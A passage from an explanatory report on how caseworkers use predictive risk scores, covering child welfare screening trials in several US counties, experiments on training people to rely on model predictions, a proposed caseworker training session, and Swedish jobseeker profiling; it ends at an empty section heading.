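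Every caseworker had to attend three hours of training. The trainers explained that the score came only from past records of child welfare referrals and public benefits, and that it didn't oblige anyone to act, but they did not cover the technical details. In the meetings, some caseworkers admitted that they hadn't read the training materials, and others didn't know which records the model used. One explained a high score by saying "there's a lot of risk factors".

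A typical referral took 12 minutes. The team reviewed the family's history, read the report and discussed it before opening the score. The screen showed a dial with a number from 1 to 20, next to a chart of the percentage of children placed away from home within two years at each score. That percentage was under 5% for scores below 9 and only 35% for a score of 20.

When the score matched what the team had already decided, the team moved on. Eiermann and colleagues never saw anyone question the score in these cases.

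Scores in the middle frustrated people. One team couldn't decide whether to investigate, opened the score, found an 8 and learned nothing from it. A caseworker on another referral called 12 "a very neutral number", and a third person called such scores useless. But an 8 meant that fewer than one child in 20 would go into a placement, which might have reassured the undecided team. Nobody noticed, because people discussed only the number on the dial and not the percentages, and an 8 out of 20 looks inconclusive. Teams would also have needed a threshold to use the percentages, and Eiermann and colleagues saw no sign of one.

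Teams talked most about the scores that surprised them. They sometimes guessed the score before looking. In one exchange, a caseworker guessed 8, learned it was 15, asked about the family's history and decided to stick with 8. More often, teams looked for reasons the model was wrong. They said it gave too much weight to the past, or to a single fact such as a parent's drinking, or that it couldn't account for the circumstances.

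Some of these reasons were good. Several families already had a social worker, so a new investigation would have added little. In another case, the team thought a score was too high because of old allegations against a parent the child no longer stayed with overnight. These are the broken-leg cases that justify an override. Other reasons were false. Caseworkers attributed scores to the parents' criminal records, which the team could see but the Douglas model did not use. One caseworker thought a score was low because the family's only record was a drunk-driving charge, but the model had no access to that charge either.

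Eiermann and colleagues found two referrals on which a high score changed the decision. In one, the team had decided against investigating an unclear report of physical abuse, but after seeing a score of 16 they began to worry about unexplained cuts. In the other, the team had turned away a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open referral. After seeing a score of 20, a caseworker told the colleagues handling that referral about the new report and proposed a joint investigation.

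The figure of two out of 207 understates the score's influence, because only some of the 207 referrals came with a score. Eiermann and colleagues also found no statistical association between scores and decisions, but their estimate is too imprecise to settle much. It is compatible with ten extra points on the scale raising the odds of an investigation by about 80% or cutting them by about 60%. The caseworkers knew about the cameras, so they may have defended their own judgment more firmly than usual.

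Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman, who ran the trial, found that teams with the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk referrals but no less likely to turn away low-risk ones, as Eiermann and colleagues report. Both of the changed decisions in the transcripts also went from no to yes. Caseworkers seem to have treated a high score as a warning, perhaps because they feared missing a child in danger more than making a needless visit.

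The Allegheny County Department of Human Services also reports two findings from an earlier version of the trial's results. Staff relied less on the score when they had better information from other sources, which is sensible. They also spent about 5% less time on each referral, or a little over half a minute of a 12-minute discussion.

### Fewer injuries without more agreement

A summary by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services identifies Larimer County as the site of a trial by the economists Grimon and Mills. The trial covered 4,681 children on 2,832 referrals between November 2020 and March 2022. Each household was assigned either to a group whose scores the teams could see or to a control group whose scores stayed hidden, and it stayed in that group if someone reported the family again. In Douglas County, assignment was by team and day, so a family reported twice could have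 a score one time and none the next, which makes any comparison of how children fared later less clear.

Larimer's teams also saw the score earlier. Someone read out the caller's account, a team member (usually the supervisor) looked up the score, and then the team talked until everyone agreed. The meeting notes record a score in 73% of the cases where one was available. Teams probably used the score more often than that, since people can forget to record it.

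The training used examples to show when the score must not decide whether to investigate. A child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse might have a low score, but state law still requires an investigation. A child with a long history might have a high score, but the team can't investigate if the new complaint doesn't describe abuse or neglect. The screen showed percentages here too, from under 0.5% at a score of 1 to 14% at 15 and 48% at 20, but as in Douglas County, the teams appear to have discussed only the score.

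The researchers used statewide hospital records to find out whether children were better off. These are a better measure than an agency's own records of removals and repeat investigations, which partly reflect the agency's behaviour. The researchers combined six kinds of hospital visit that can be signs of maltreatment, such as injuries, urgent admissions and exposure to drugs, into one index of harm. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower among children whose scores the teams could see. A standard deviation measures how much the index varies from child to child. If the score had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance slightly less than 5% of the time.

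Injury admissions fell by 21%, from 0.17 per child to 0.13, according to the paper's February 2026 version. Earlier versions gave 29%. The 21% is less certain than the result for the index, since chance alone would produce a difference this large about 7% of the time. The researchers chose the six kinds of visit in advance but not the way of combining them, which is another reason for some caution. However, all six became less common. The software failed for 11% of the children whose scores should have appeared, and those children fared about as well as the control group, as one would expect if seeing the score made the difference.

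The largest change was among the children with the most hospital visits. The share of children in the worst 1% on the index fell by 60%, or about 20 fewer children. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but they used it to estimate whether the tool paid for itself. At a public cost of at least $62,500 for each maltreated child, preventing 20 cases would save at least $1.25 million, while the tool cost about $280,000 over two years.

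The teams did not achieve any of this by agreeing with the score. They investigated about 30% of children with or without it, and children with high scores were no more likely to be investigated than before. An early draft reported that teams with the tool became less likely to investigate high-risk families. The researchers later traced that result to 544 children whose referrals had gone to overflow meetings where nobody looked at the tool, and left those children out.

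There are good reasons not to investigate every family with a high score. Of the children with the highest score, 30% had already had an investigation in the previous year, so another might have done little for them.

### How a score can help people who don't follow it

The researchers' explanation is that teams with the score chose better among children with similar scores. They test this mainly by comparing the children whom teams turned away with and without the score. Random assignment meant that the two groups of children started out in equal danger, and the agency did not investigate those it turned away. If the children turned away by teams with the score then had fewer hospital visits, those teams must have been better at recognising who was safe. The harm index for these children was 0.06 standard deviations lower than for those turned away by teams without the score, a difference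 that is only just statistically significant at the looser 10% level.

Investigators' findings support this. Without seeing the score, they found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited from the group with scores, compared with 6% in the control group.

The meeting notes suggest how the scores might have helped. When a score was available, the notes were somewhat more likely to mention siblings or custody, and to use words such as "new", "prior" and "immediate" that separate the present complaint from the past. The model summarised a history that caseworkers would otherwise have had to piece together themselves, which may have left them more time to think about the present. Almost all the benefit came in complicated referrals, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes.

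This account requires investigations to prevent a lot of harm. If the 70% of children the teams turned away were safer by 0.06 standard deviations, then the 30% they investigated must have been in more danger by about 0.14 (0.06 × 70 ÷ 30). Yet the overall fall of 0.05 implies that the investigated children suffered slightly less harm than those investigated in the control group. The investigations must therefore have prevented about 0.17 standard deviations more harm per child than they did in the control group. For comparison, children who went into foster care during the trial scored 0.46 higher on the index than those who did not. An effect of 0.17 is large for a visit and any help that follows, although the margins of error are wide enough to allow for a smaller one.

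The score's value may also have mattered little, because looking it up may simply have reminded teams to consider the family's history. The researchers think the value played some part, since the changes in discussion and decisions varied with it, but they can't rule out a reminder effect. If the score served only as a reminder, a checklist might have worked as well.

### Would a binding rule have done better?

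The Larimer researchers couldn't test a group in which the score alone decided, because state law requires investigating some children with low scores and forbids investigating some with high scores. Instead, they estimated what would have happened in the control group if the agency had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Where the team had made the same choice as this rule, the researchers used the actual outcome. Where the team had investigated a child whom the rule would have left alone, they assumed that the child would have been just as well off without the visit, which favours the rule. For children whom only the rule would have investigated, they tried a range of figures for how much a visit helps.

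Teams with the score did better than the binding rule under any realistic assumption about the benefit of a visit, but the difference was within the margin of error. The researchers conclude that people and algorithm together would outperform the algorithm alone. Their results don't establish this for harm to children. They show only that, even with generous assumptions, a binding rule had no detectable advantage over letting people use the score as they liked.

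A more realistic option is to investigate by default only the children with the top scores, as in Allegheny County. This would help if teams were turning away high-scoring children who later came to harm. In the control group, where teams could not see the score, children with a score of 20 who were turned away later had a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. Where teams could see the score, the figure was only 0.1. Those teams had apparently picked out most of the endangered children with top scores without a default, so adding one would have led to many more investigations for little gain. Few children had a score of 20, and chance could produce a gap this size about 7% of the time, but this is the best evidence available on what such a default would add to a score that staff already see.

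The rule would also have led the agency to investigate significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than caseworkers did without a score.

The evidence on Black families is much more limited. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services cites the 2022 version of the Larimer study as evidence of a 50% smaller gap between Black and white children in investigation rates and a 56% smaller gap in injury hospitalisations. Only 170 of the 4,681 children were recorded as Black, and some of the comparisons use groups of 23. The current version still estimates that the score made teams less likely to investigate low-risk Black children. But it corrects a software error in the earlier test of gaps in harm, and the narrowing of those gaps is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

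### Morning meetings and afternoon meetings

Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, reach a less encouraging conclusion about advisory scores. They study a large county in the western United States where, for technical reasons, the score could appear in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. They do not name the county, which may be one of those already discussed. Its model used the same numbers of past records and facts as the Douglas model, but the county launched it in December 2021, well after the Douglas trial. Vaithianathan belongs to the centre that developed the Douglas tool, so this study, unlike the Colorado trials, is not an outside evaluation.

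Haim and Vaithianathan report that teams with access to the score investigated slightly fewer low-risk families, but not more high-risk ones. These teams also sent more of the cases they accepted to a gentler form of assessment. The effects faded over time, even though staff consulted the tool more often. Perhaps caseworkers had learned to predict the score and no longer needed it, or they looked at it without changing their decisions.

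The study is a weak basis for either conclusion. After the launch, morning teams investigated 48% of children and afternoon teams 37%. Judging whether the score contributed to that gap requires knowing how large the gap was before the launch, but the county's timestamps were too unreliable to show which referrals had gone to which session. The paper describes a method for comparing the change in the morning with the change in the afternoon, then later reports that the timestamps made this impossible. Its discussion associates the tool with fewer investigations, but its figures show that staff investigated 46% of the children when they used the tool and 39% when they did not.

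One of its findings concerns the colours the software gave to scores, from green for the lowest risk to red for the highest. Families just inside the red band were more likely to be investigated than almost identical families just outside it, although the county had never told staff what to do about a red score. If the colour caused the difference, whoever chooses the bands is setting a threshold, whether they mean to or not. However, families just inside the "low" band were *less* likely to be investigated than those just inside the "very low" band, the opposite of the effect a warning should have. Both results may be noise.

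Haim and Vaithianathan think agencies face a dilemma, because advice that people can ignore may have no effect, and making it effective may require turning it into a rule. They suggest a presumption that every high or very high score leads to an investigation, which the team could override if it gives its reasons. About a third of the children in their comparison of the two sessions had such scores, so the presumption would cover far more families than a default for top scores alone.

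Haim and Vaithianathan defend the presumption on the grounds that the score predicted removals from home much better than the teams' decisions did. But teams deciding whether to investigate have to judge the present allegation, which Haim and Vaithianathan acknowledge the model leaves out, rather than forecast removal. The selective labels problem arises here too, since an investigation that leads to help may prevent a removal. The Larimer results count against the presumption, because the children whom teams turned away despite a high score did not do much worse than average.

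### Giving the score to supervisors

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomized evaluation from Northampton County, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. The trial covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Supervisors in one group received a risk score with the usual case records.

People did act on high scores here. Children with the highest predicted risk became more likely to enter foster care or receive services, while little changed for children at lower risk. Reports of further maltreatment fell. Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities.

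Fewer reports are an improvement if they reflect less maltreatment, but part of the fall could be because children in foster care are no longer at home for a neighbour or a teacher to worry about. Foster care is also a far more serious step than a visit from an investigator. More foster care is an improvement only if those children were better off for leaving home, and neither the number of placements nor the number of later reports measures that.

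### Why the results differ

All four places left the final decision to people, and the results still varied:

| Place | Who saw the score, and when | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Douglas County | A team, after its first decision | Slightly more investigations of high-risk referrals |
| Larimer County | A team, before its discussion | The same number of investigations, but less harm to children |
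| Unnamed county | A team, in morning meetings only | Slightly fewer investigations of low-risk families, for a while |
| Northampton County | Supervisors, with the case records | More placements and services for children at highest risk, and fewer later reports |

Timing is the most obvious possible explanation for the difference between Douglas and Larimer. Douglas teams saw the score after they had decided, and the transcripts are full of people defending their decisions. Larimer teams saw it before they decided, and it seems to have affected what they talked about. Douglas County chose the later moment because it worried that teams would defer to the score. The Larimer results suggest that this worry was exaggerated, at least for teams that know what the score leaves out. If Larimer teams had simply deferred to the score, their agreement with it would have risen, but it did not.

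Training explains less than one might hope. Both counties taught caseworkers that the score summarised the past and was only one consideration. Larimer added worked examples of when to disregard the score, and its supervisors could still correctly describe what the score covered at the end of the trial. That may have helped. But teams in both counties discussed the rank even though they had the percentages in front of them, so neither county's training got them to use the percentages, which were more informative.

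Team discussion can't explain the difference, because teams made the decisions in Douglas, Larimer and the unnamed county. It may still have protected all three from automation bias, since a caseworker who wants to follow the score blindly has to persuade several colleagues. The Larimer researchers checked whether larger teams gained more from the score but could not tell.

In Northampton, it may matter that the score went to supervisors, who had the authority to direct attention and services. They were also deciding how closely to look at a case, whereas the Colorado teams were choosing whether to open an investigation. A high score might carry more weight with a supervisor than with a team, or more weight in decisions about how closely to look, and the trial can't separate these two explanations.

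The results from Douglas and Larimer may differ less than they appear to. In Douglas County, Eiermann and colleagues counted decisions that changed after the team saw a score and looked for a link between scores and decisions. The Larimer teams would also have shown no such link, since their investigations did not follow the score, yet the children in their cases had fewer injuries. The Douglas study could have missed a similar benefit because its transcripts record what teams said and decided but not what happened to the children.

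Small samples make these results harder to judge. Larimer's main result, based on 4,681 children, was only just statistically significant. The trial had little chance of detecting effects on rarer outcomes. If the score had changed the number of removals by 15%, the chance of detecting the change would have been about one in five. So the lack of a detected effect on removals in Larimer does not conflict with the increase in placements in Northampton.

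A county could test when to show the score by presenting it before the discussion on some referrals and after it on others. It could test training by giving some teams practice with the percentages. The $6 million in federal grants offered in 2026 would cover about 20 tools at Larimer's price, enough to try several versions and follow the children afterwards.

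## Experiments on teaching people to use model predictions

The evidence about training comes from experiments. Most were short, and many used members of the public in place of officials. The trials in Douglas and Larimer counties can't measure the effect of training, because the counties trained their caseworkers first and then randomized who saw the score.

Some of these experiments measure understanding, such as whether people can work out how many flagged referrals are true cases. Others measure reliance, meaning how often people follow the model and whether they do so more when it is right. A few measure the quality of the decisions. Training that improves one of these may not improve the others. For example, a caseworker could define the score perfectly and still ignore it, and a team could follow the model more often without protecting any more children.

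### What people do before anyone teaches them

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, 605 people saw a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. People were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert, so the experiment showed no sign of automation bias.

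The second experiment, with 904 people, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. People were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. But when they repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants, the pattern did not appear. They suggest that a recent scandal, in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefit cases, had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, training might have a similar effect. But the experiment did not randomize exposure to the scandal, and civil servants may differ from the public in other ways.

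Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, showed Dutch police officers a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. Officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and adding an explanation did not affect their trust. Relying on intuition offers some protection against a faulty system, but officers who follow advice only when they already agree with it gain nothing from it, because it never changes their decisions.

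The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment with professionals, which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) describe in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. First, 528 people in Italy and Germany added up as many sets of numbers as they could in five minutes, which might matter to an employer, and decided how much of a loan to pay back, which might matter to a lender. Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals looked at 12 pairs of these people and chose whom to hire or lend to. The professionals' pay depended on how one of the people they chose had performed.

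Some professionals decided alone, while others had advice from one of two models. The "fair" model did not use gender or nationality. The "generic" model used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The screen showed the model's grade for each characteristic.

Most of the professionals would have earned more by always following either model, but they made little use of them. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and they earned no more with a model than without one. (The models would probably do less well on new people, because the researchers had trained them on these same applicants.)

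The researchers warned people with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and told people with the fair model that relying on it would prevent discrimination. Both groups followed their models equally often. No group used the generic model without a warning, so the experiment can't isolate the warning's effect, but the warning clearly didn't make people more suspicious of the biased generic model than others were of the fair one.

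The advice still affected who got chosen. Professionals without a model favoured women. With the fair model this preference disappeared, and with the generic model they favoured men over women and Germans over Italians. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people overrode the fair model to suit their own preferences. The results support a weaker claim, because those preferences influenced choices about as much with a model as without one.

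In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants asked for guidance on when to override and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), by the Commission's EU Policy Lab, recommends both, along with training and giving people data about their own performance and possible biases. The experiment did not test any of these measures.

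Other experiments find the opposite fault, that people follow the model too readily. Zhang found that lay people doing simple tasks were especially prone to this when decisions were hard and after they had used the system repeatedly. Listing the factors behind a recommendation did not fix the problem. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. The model was right on 46 and wrong on 76. Seeing its top answers made people much more accurate on the questions it got right but no more accurate on those it got wrong. The paper treats this as overreliance and reports that people adopted wrong answers more often than not. The difference in improvement alone is weaker evidence, because wrong advice would not be expected to help. That difference did not appear when people answered smaller parts of a question without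 seeing the model's answers.

Professionals in these studies mostly had their own opinions and underused the advice, while lay people facing hard questions relied on it too much. A course that teaches scepticism could therefore help a new caseworker but make an experienced one worse. An agency needs to know whether its staff underuse or overuse the advice before it decides how to train them.

### Counts and pictures

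Researchers have studied number formats the longest. The idea, which Munro recommended to child protection workers, is to replace percentages with natural frequencies. These are counts that start from the whole group, such as "of 10,000 referrals, 500 are true cases, and the model flags 300 of those".

Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998), in *Using Natural Frequencies to Improve Diagnostic Inferences*, gave 48 doctors problems about how likely a patient with a positive test was to have a disease. The doctors got 10% of them right when the information came as probabilities and 46% when it came as natural frequencies, which are counts of people. McDowell and Jacobs (2017), in *Meta-Analysis of the Effect of Natural Frequencies on Bayesian Reasoning*, combined results from 35 articles and found a smaller improvement, from about 4% correct to about 24%, so most people still got the answer wrong with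 natural frequencies.

Pictures help further, such as an icon array that shows 100 small figures with 24 of them shaded. *Visual Representation of Statistical Information Improves Diagnostic Inferences in Doctors and Their Patients* (Garcia-Retamero and Hoffrage, 2013) reports an experiment in which 81 doctors and 81 patients solved diagnostic problems stated in either probabilities or natural frequencies, half of them with a visual aid. The visual aid improved accuracy even for people given natural frequencies. Doctors did better than patients, but only because they were better with numbers.

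In these studies, the researchers had already converted the probabilities into counts. A caseworker who does well with a table of counts may struggle again when the next report uses percentages. In *Teaching Bayesian Reasoning in Less Than Two Hours*, Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer (2001) taught people to do the conversion themselves. Their computer tutorial showed one group how to turn probabilities into counts, using grids and tree diagrams. Another group learned to put the probabilities into Bayes's rule, the standard formula. Both groups could apply what they had learned to new problems. The group that learned to use counts improved more at first and kept more of the improvement in later tests, the last about three months after training.

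This is good evidence that a short course can improve understanding and that the improvement can last. It does not show how training affects decisions or reliance on predictions, because participants solved textbook problems and did not have to decide whether to visit a family.

Natural frequencies help people work out the chance that a flagged case is a true one. Caseworkers don't need that help if the software displays a calibrated probability, such as 35%, because that number is already the answer. Natural frequencies are more useful where staff see only a flag or a label such as "high risk". No format helps staff who don't look at it, and the teams in Douglas and Larimer had percentages on the screen but discussed the rank.

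### Practice on old cases

A caseworker learns little about a model from ordinary work, because the outcome may take two years to appear and often nobody tells her what it was. Training on past cases avoids the wait. *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues, 2022) sketches two exercises for hotline screeners. In one, the screener reads a real past referral, combines her own judgment with the model's prediction, decides, and gets immediate feedback. In the other, she guesses the score the model will give and finds out how close she was.

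Allegheny screeners and some Douglas teams already played a game among themselves of guessing the model's score. The game probably teaches people how the model behaves, but even learning to predict the score perfectly doesn't teach a screener when to disagree with it.

The paper recommends designing such training backwards, with the agency first deciding what staff should be able to do, such as recognising cases in which the model is less reliable. The agency then decides how to tell whether staff can do it, and writes the lessons last. The second step is the hardest. Kawakami and colleagues object to one obvious test, counting how often the trainee's decision matches the outcome the model predicts, because it assumes workers should learn to act as the system would.

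Suppose a screener declines to investigate a report that a 15-year-old is missing school, despite a high risk score, and a judge orders the child's removal 18 months later. If she is graded against the outcome the model predicts, her decision counts as a mistake. But her job was to judge whether this report called for an investigation, and a visit might have changed nothing. A trainee who wanted a good grade would learn to copy the model's score instead of making that judgment.

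In *Training Towards Critical Use*, Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues (2023) propose a different standard, which they call critical use. It is the ability to weigh a prediction against knowledge that the person has and the model lacks. The standard applies to how someone reaches a decision, so a trainee can meet it even if she disagrees with the model and the predicted outcome then occurs. In a randomized online experiment on child maltreatment screening, they tested whether practice could teach this ability. Novices made decisions with AI predictions in a setting where mistakes had no consequences and they could work through cases much faster than on the job.

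With practice, the novices' disagreements with the model came to resemble those of experienced workers. Their written explanations showed that they had used the case narrative, which was not an input to the model, to judge when to rely on the prediction.

This is the most relevant training experiment for agencies like Allegheny's, but its result is about reliance on the model, and it is less clear whether decisions improved. Experienced workers are a sensible comparison, but they can be wrong too. Allegheny's supervisors routinely overrode high scores for teenagers, and hospital data suggest that they underestimated the danger those teenagers were in. Novices who learned to imitate these supervisors would have learned this error as well as their skills.

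Another drawback of judging people by their reasoning alone is that they can justify almost any override by citing something the model doesn't know. This is why Meehl wanted to count how often clinicians were right when they gave such reasons. Agencies could do both by having trainers check whether a trainee's reason refers to a relevant fact the model lacks, and by tracking how families fared after such overrides over many cases.

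### Showing people where the model fails

People are slow to learn where a model does badly from randomly chosen cases if such cases are rare. *Teaching Humans When to Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2022) describes a method for selecting a small set of examples that together represent where an AI system does well and where it does badly. The learner works through each example with the AI's help and tries to write a rule for when to rely on the AI.

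In one experiment, online workers answered questions that required combining facts from several passages of text. Workers who drew the right lessons from the examples performed better afterwards, but this doesn't establish that the lessons helped, since those workers may simply have been more capable.

A follow-up by Mozannar and colleagues (2023), *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, gives learners rules about when to trust the AI. An algorithm finds groups of cases in which people tend to trust the AI too much or too little, a language model describes each group in words, and the learner studies the descriptions with examples. Few training experiments improve decision quality, but this onboarding raised accuracy by about five percentage points when people had to spot traffic lights in blurred photographs of roads. It did not help them with multiple-choice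 exam questions, which suggests that the benefit depends heavily on the task.

Both studies used tasks with a correct answer that researchers could look up, such as whether a photograph contains a traffic light. A risk score of 24% can't be wrong about one family in the same way, so an agency would have to look for groups of families whose actual rate differs from the predicted one. It would also face the selective labels problem.

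Agencies can teach officials about some of a model's weak spots without using an algorithm to find them. A model that relies on one county's records will have little data on a family that moved there last month. Facts entered after the software calculated the score can't have affected it. During Allegheny's software fault, the model treated some facts as zero, so a low score for a family with a long case file would have been a useful warning.

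### Deciding before seeing the score

Agencies can also change the procedure for using predictions instead of teaching people more about them. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three procedures, called cognitive forcing, meant to make people think before accepting an AI's suggestion. In one, people decided first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer. In another, they saw the suggestion only if they asked for it. In the third, they had to wait for it. The 199 participants chose ingredient swaps to make meals healthier.

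These procedures reduced how often people followed the AI when it was wrong, compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation straight away. People liked the most effective procedures least. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the least help.

*Open Questions Towards Skill Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) reports that such techniques have reduced overreliance and improved decisions in several studies. However, researchers have mostly tested them over short periods, and in many of the studies people using AI did not outperform the better of the two working alone. The techniques also demand extra effort, so a caseworker with 30 referrals waiting may start typing anything into the box for her first judgment.

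Deciding before seeing the score could also make people defend their decision, as the Douglas teams often did. To limit this, each person could privately write down a provisional view before the score appears, and the team could talk only afterwards, so that nobody has argued for a position in front of colleagues before seeing the score.

Private notes might matter more for teams than for people who decide alone. *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared groups with individuals on predicting whether defendants would reoffend. The groups relied on the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. This is a reason to doubt that discussion alone protects a team from automation bias, although the participants were people recruited for an experiment, not caseworkers who meet every morning.

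### A sample session for caseworkers

The following session would take about three hours, the same length as Douglas County's training. It uses the invented county from earlier, where the model flags 1,250 of 10,000 referrals, 300 of the flagged families are true cases, and the threshold for investigating is 10%. No one has tested the whole session. Experiments support some of its parts, and others are only reasonable responses to mistakes researchers have seen caseworkers make.

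In a 15-minute segment on what the score predicts, the trainer explains that it uses past records to estimate the chance that a court will remove the child from home within two years. It does not measure whether today's allegation is true, how urgent it is, or whether a visit would help. Each caseworker then writes down what a high score means for a family reported for the first time in years, and the trainer corrects the answers immediately. Surveys that ask staff whether they understand the score are a poor substitute for this exercise, because people can be confident and mistaken. Misunderstandings about what the score means are well documented in Allegheny and Douglas, but no one has tested whether correcting them changes decisions.

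In a 40-minute exercise on counts of people, the trainer hands out a picture of 100 flagged families with 24 shaded and asks the caseworkers to build the table behind it. They then build one for a county where only 1% of referrals are true cases and the model works equally well. Of 10,000 referrals, 100 are true cases. The model flags 60 of these and 990 of the other 9,900, so 60 of its 1,050 flags are right, or about 6%. Building the counts is the part with the best evidence, since people who learned to do it in Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer's tutorial remembered how. The effect on real casework is untested.

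The trainer also explains that the county investigates at a predicted risk of 10% because its managers judge missing a true case to be nine times as bad as making a needless visit. A caseworker who disagrees with that ratio can say so in training, rather than by overriding individual scores later.

*Facts the model doesn't use (25 minutes).* Caseworkers sort cards into facts that the model has used and facts that it hasn't. A mother's earlier referrals go in the first pile. A grandmother who moved in last week and the caller's description of a bruise go in the second. If managers fear that staff will manipulate the score, the trainer can name the kinds of data without revealing the weights. This untested exercise addresses the Douglas caseworkers' habit of blaming scores on criminal records that the model didn't use.

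Each caseworker spends 70 minutes on 12 practice cases, which are old referrals with the names removed. For each one, she reads the report, writes a provisional decision and a rough estimate of the risk, and only then sees the score. She then makes a final decision and, if it goes against the score, names the fact that justifies the decision.

In one case, a neighbour reports that a nine-year-old is often alone in the evenings. The caseworker decides not to investigate, then learns that the model has flagged the family. She points to the grandmother, who is now at home every evening and isn't in the model's data. The trainer agrees that this is the right kind of reason and asks whether it is strong enough to bring the risk from 24% to below 10%.

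The trainer can put the same question in terms of odds. A risk of 24% means odds of 24 to 76, or about 0.32, and a risk of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, or about 0.11. To lower the risk from 24% to 10%, a new fact has to be almost three times as common among flagged families where the child is not removed as among those where the child is. A live-in grandmother might meet that standard, but a mother sounding sincere on the telephone probably doesn't. For a family that the model did not flag, where the average risk is about 2%, a worrying fact has to be nearly five times as common among families where the child is later removed to push the risk above 10%.

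Kawakami and colleagues' experiment supports using practice cases. Buçinca and colleagues' supports writing down a judgment before seeing the prediction, at least for people who tend to defer to the model. Whether caseworkers can use the comparison of odds is unknown.

Two of the referrals exist in two versions that differ only in the family's apparent ethnic background, and half the trainees get each version. The trainer compares how often each half followed the score. This design, borrowed from the Dutch experiments, shows trainees any evidence of selective adherence in their own group. In a room of 20, a modest difference could easily be chance, so the agency should combine results from many sessions before drawing conclusions. The exercise is untested as a way to reduce bias.

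*Feedback (30 minutes).* After each practice case, the trainer comments on the caseworker's reason and reveals what happened to the family. The reason deserves more attention than the outcome. If the nine-year-old stayed at home, that is only weak evidence that the override was right, because most flagged families have the same outcome. The trainer should also say whether staff investigated at the time, because a visit may have changed the outcome.

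Even a caseworker's whole record from one session is too short to judge her by. Suppose she dismisses ten flagged referrals for worthless reasons, so that each has a 24% chance of being a true case. There is more than a 25% chance that at most one of the ten will be a true case, and her judgment will then appear to meet the county's standard. With 100 such dismissals, the chance of a rate that low is well under 1%. The county should therefore pool overrides across staff and sort them by reason. It might find that "another relative now lives in the home" is usually a good reason to dismiss a flag and that "the history is old" usually isn't. It could then teach this at the next session. Allegheny plans such feedback, and the professionals in the European experiment asked for something similar, but no experiment has shown that it improves overrides.

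About three months later, caseworkers take a short test with new cases. If the county trains a randomly chosen half of its staff first, it can compare them with the half still waiting. The test should include a counting problem, some referrals where the score is misleading, and some where the score is right and the caseworker's first instinct is likely to be wrong. If the course improves results only on the referrals where the score is misleading, it may only have taught people to distrust the model.

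## Employment offices in Sweden, Austria and Poland

Employment offices use risk scores to decide who gets which kind of help. Someone who will soon find a job anyway needs little from the office, while someone who won't may need a coach or a training course. About a third of OECD countries sort jobseekers with a statistical tool, according to Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*. Sweden, Austria and Poland all gave caseworkers the last word, but on different terms:

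| | Who was meant to get the most help | What caseworkers could do |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden, 2020 to 2023 | People least likely to find work alone | Override freely in some directions, but only with a reason or a committee's approval in others |
| Austria, planned for 2021 | People with middling prospects | Correct any result, with instructions to do so if it seemed wrong |
| Poland, 2014 to 2019 | People with middling prospects | Change any result, which they almost never did |

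### How Sweden sorts jobseekers

A person who loses a job in Sweden registers online and books a remote meeting, usually within two weeks. The employment agency's software combines what she enters, such as her age, education and preferred occupation, with the agency's records and some facts about her postcode area. From these 26 inputs, it predicts how likely she is to find work by herself within six months. It then recommends independent search, job search assistance (coaching, interview practice and job referrals from a private firm) or intensive support, such as vocational training or a language course.

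The caseworker sees the recommendation but not the score, so she can't tell whether a jobseeker missed the cutoff narrowly or by a wide margin. Jobseekers who missed it narrowly are much better candidates for an override.

At the meeting, the official asks 11 standard questions on topics such as health, commuting and whether the person expects to have a job within three months. If the answers show that an input is wrong, she can correct it and run the model again. About 5% of the model runs at first meetings change the recommendation. Correcting an input is often better than overriding the recommendation, because the model then calculates how much the correction matters.

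In 2022, caseworkers' authority to override the model depended on the direction of the override. The agency strongly advised them not to depart from a recommendation of job search assistance, and those who did had to record a reason. They needed a committee's approval to move someone into job search assistance against the recommendation. They could make any other override without approval or explanation, such as sending someone on a vocational course when the model had recommended that the person search for work alone.

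The agency controlled access to job search assistance most tightly because deciding who got it was the model's main purpose. It paid private firms to provide the assistance, and paid them more for people with poorer prospects so that they wouldn't concentrate on the easy cases. But job search assistance made up fewer than 5% of recommendations in 2022. Jobseekers normally qualified only after 250 days out of work, a threshold lowered to 180 days in September. Rambjer's results are therefore mostly about overrides that needed no permission.

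### What strict adherence would have produced

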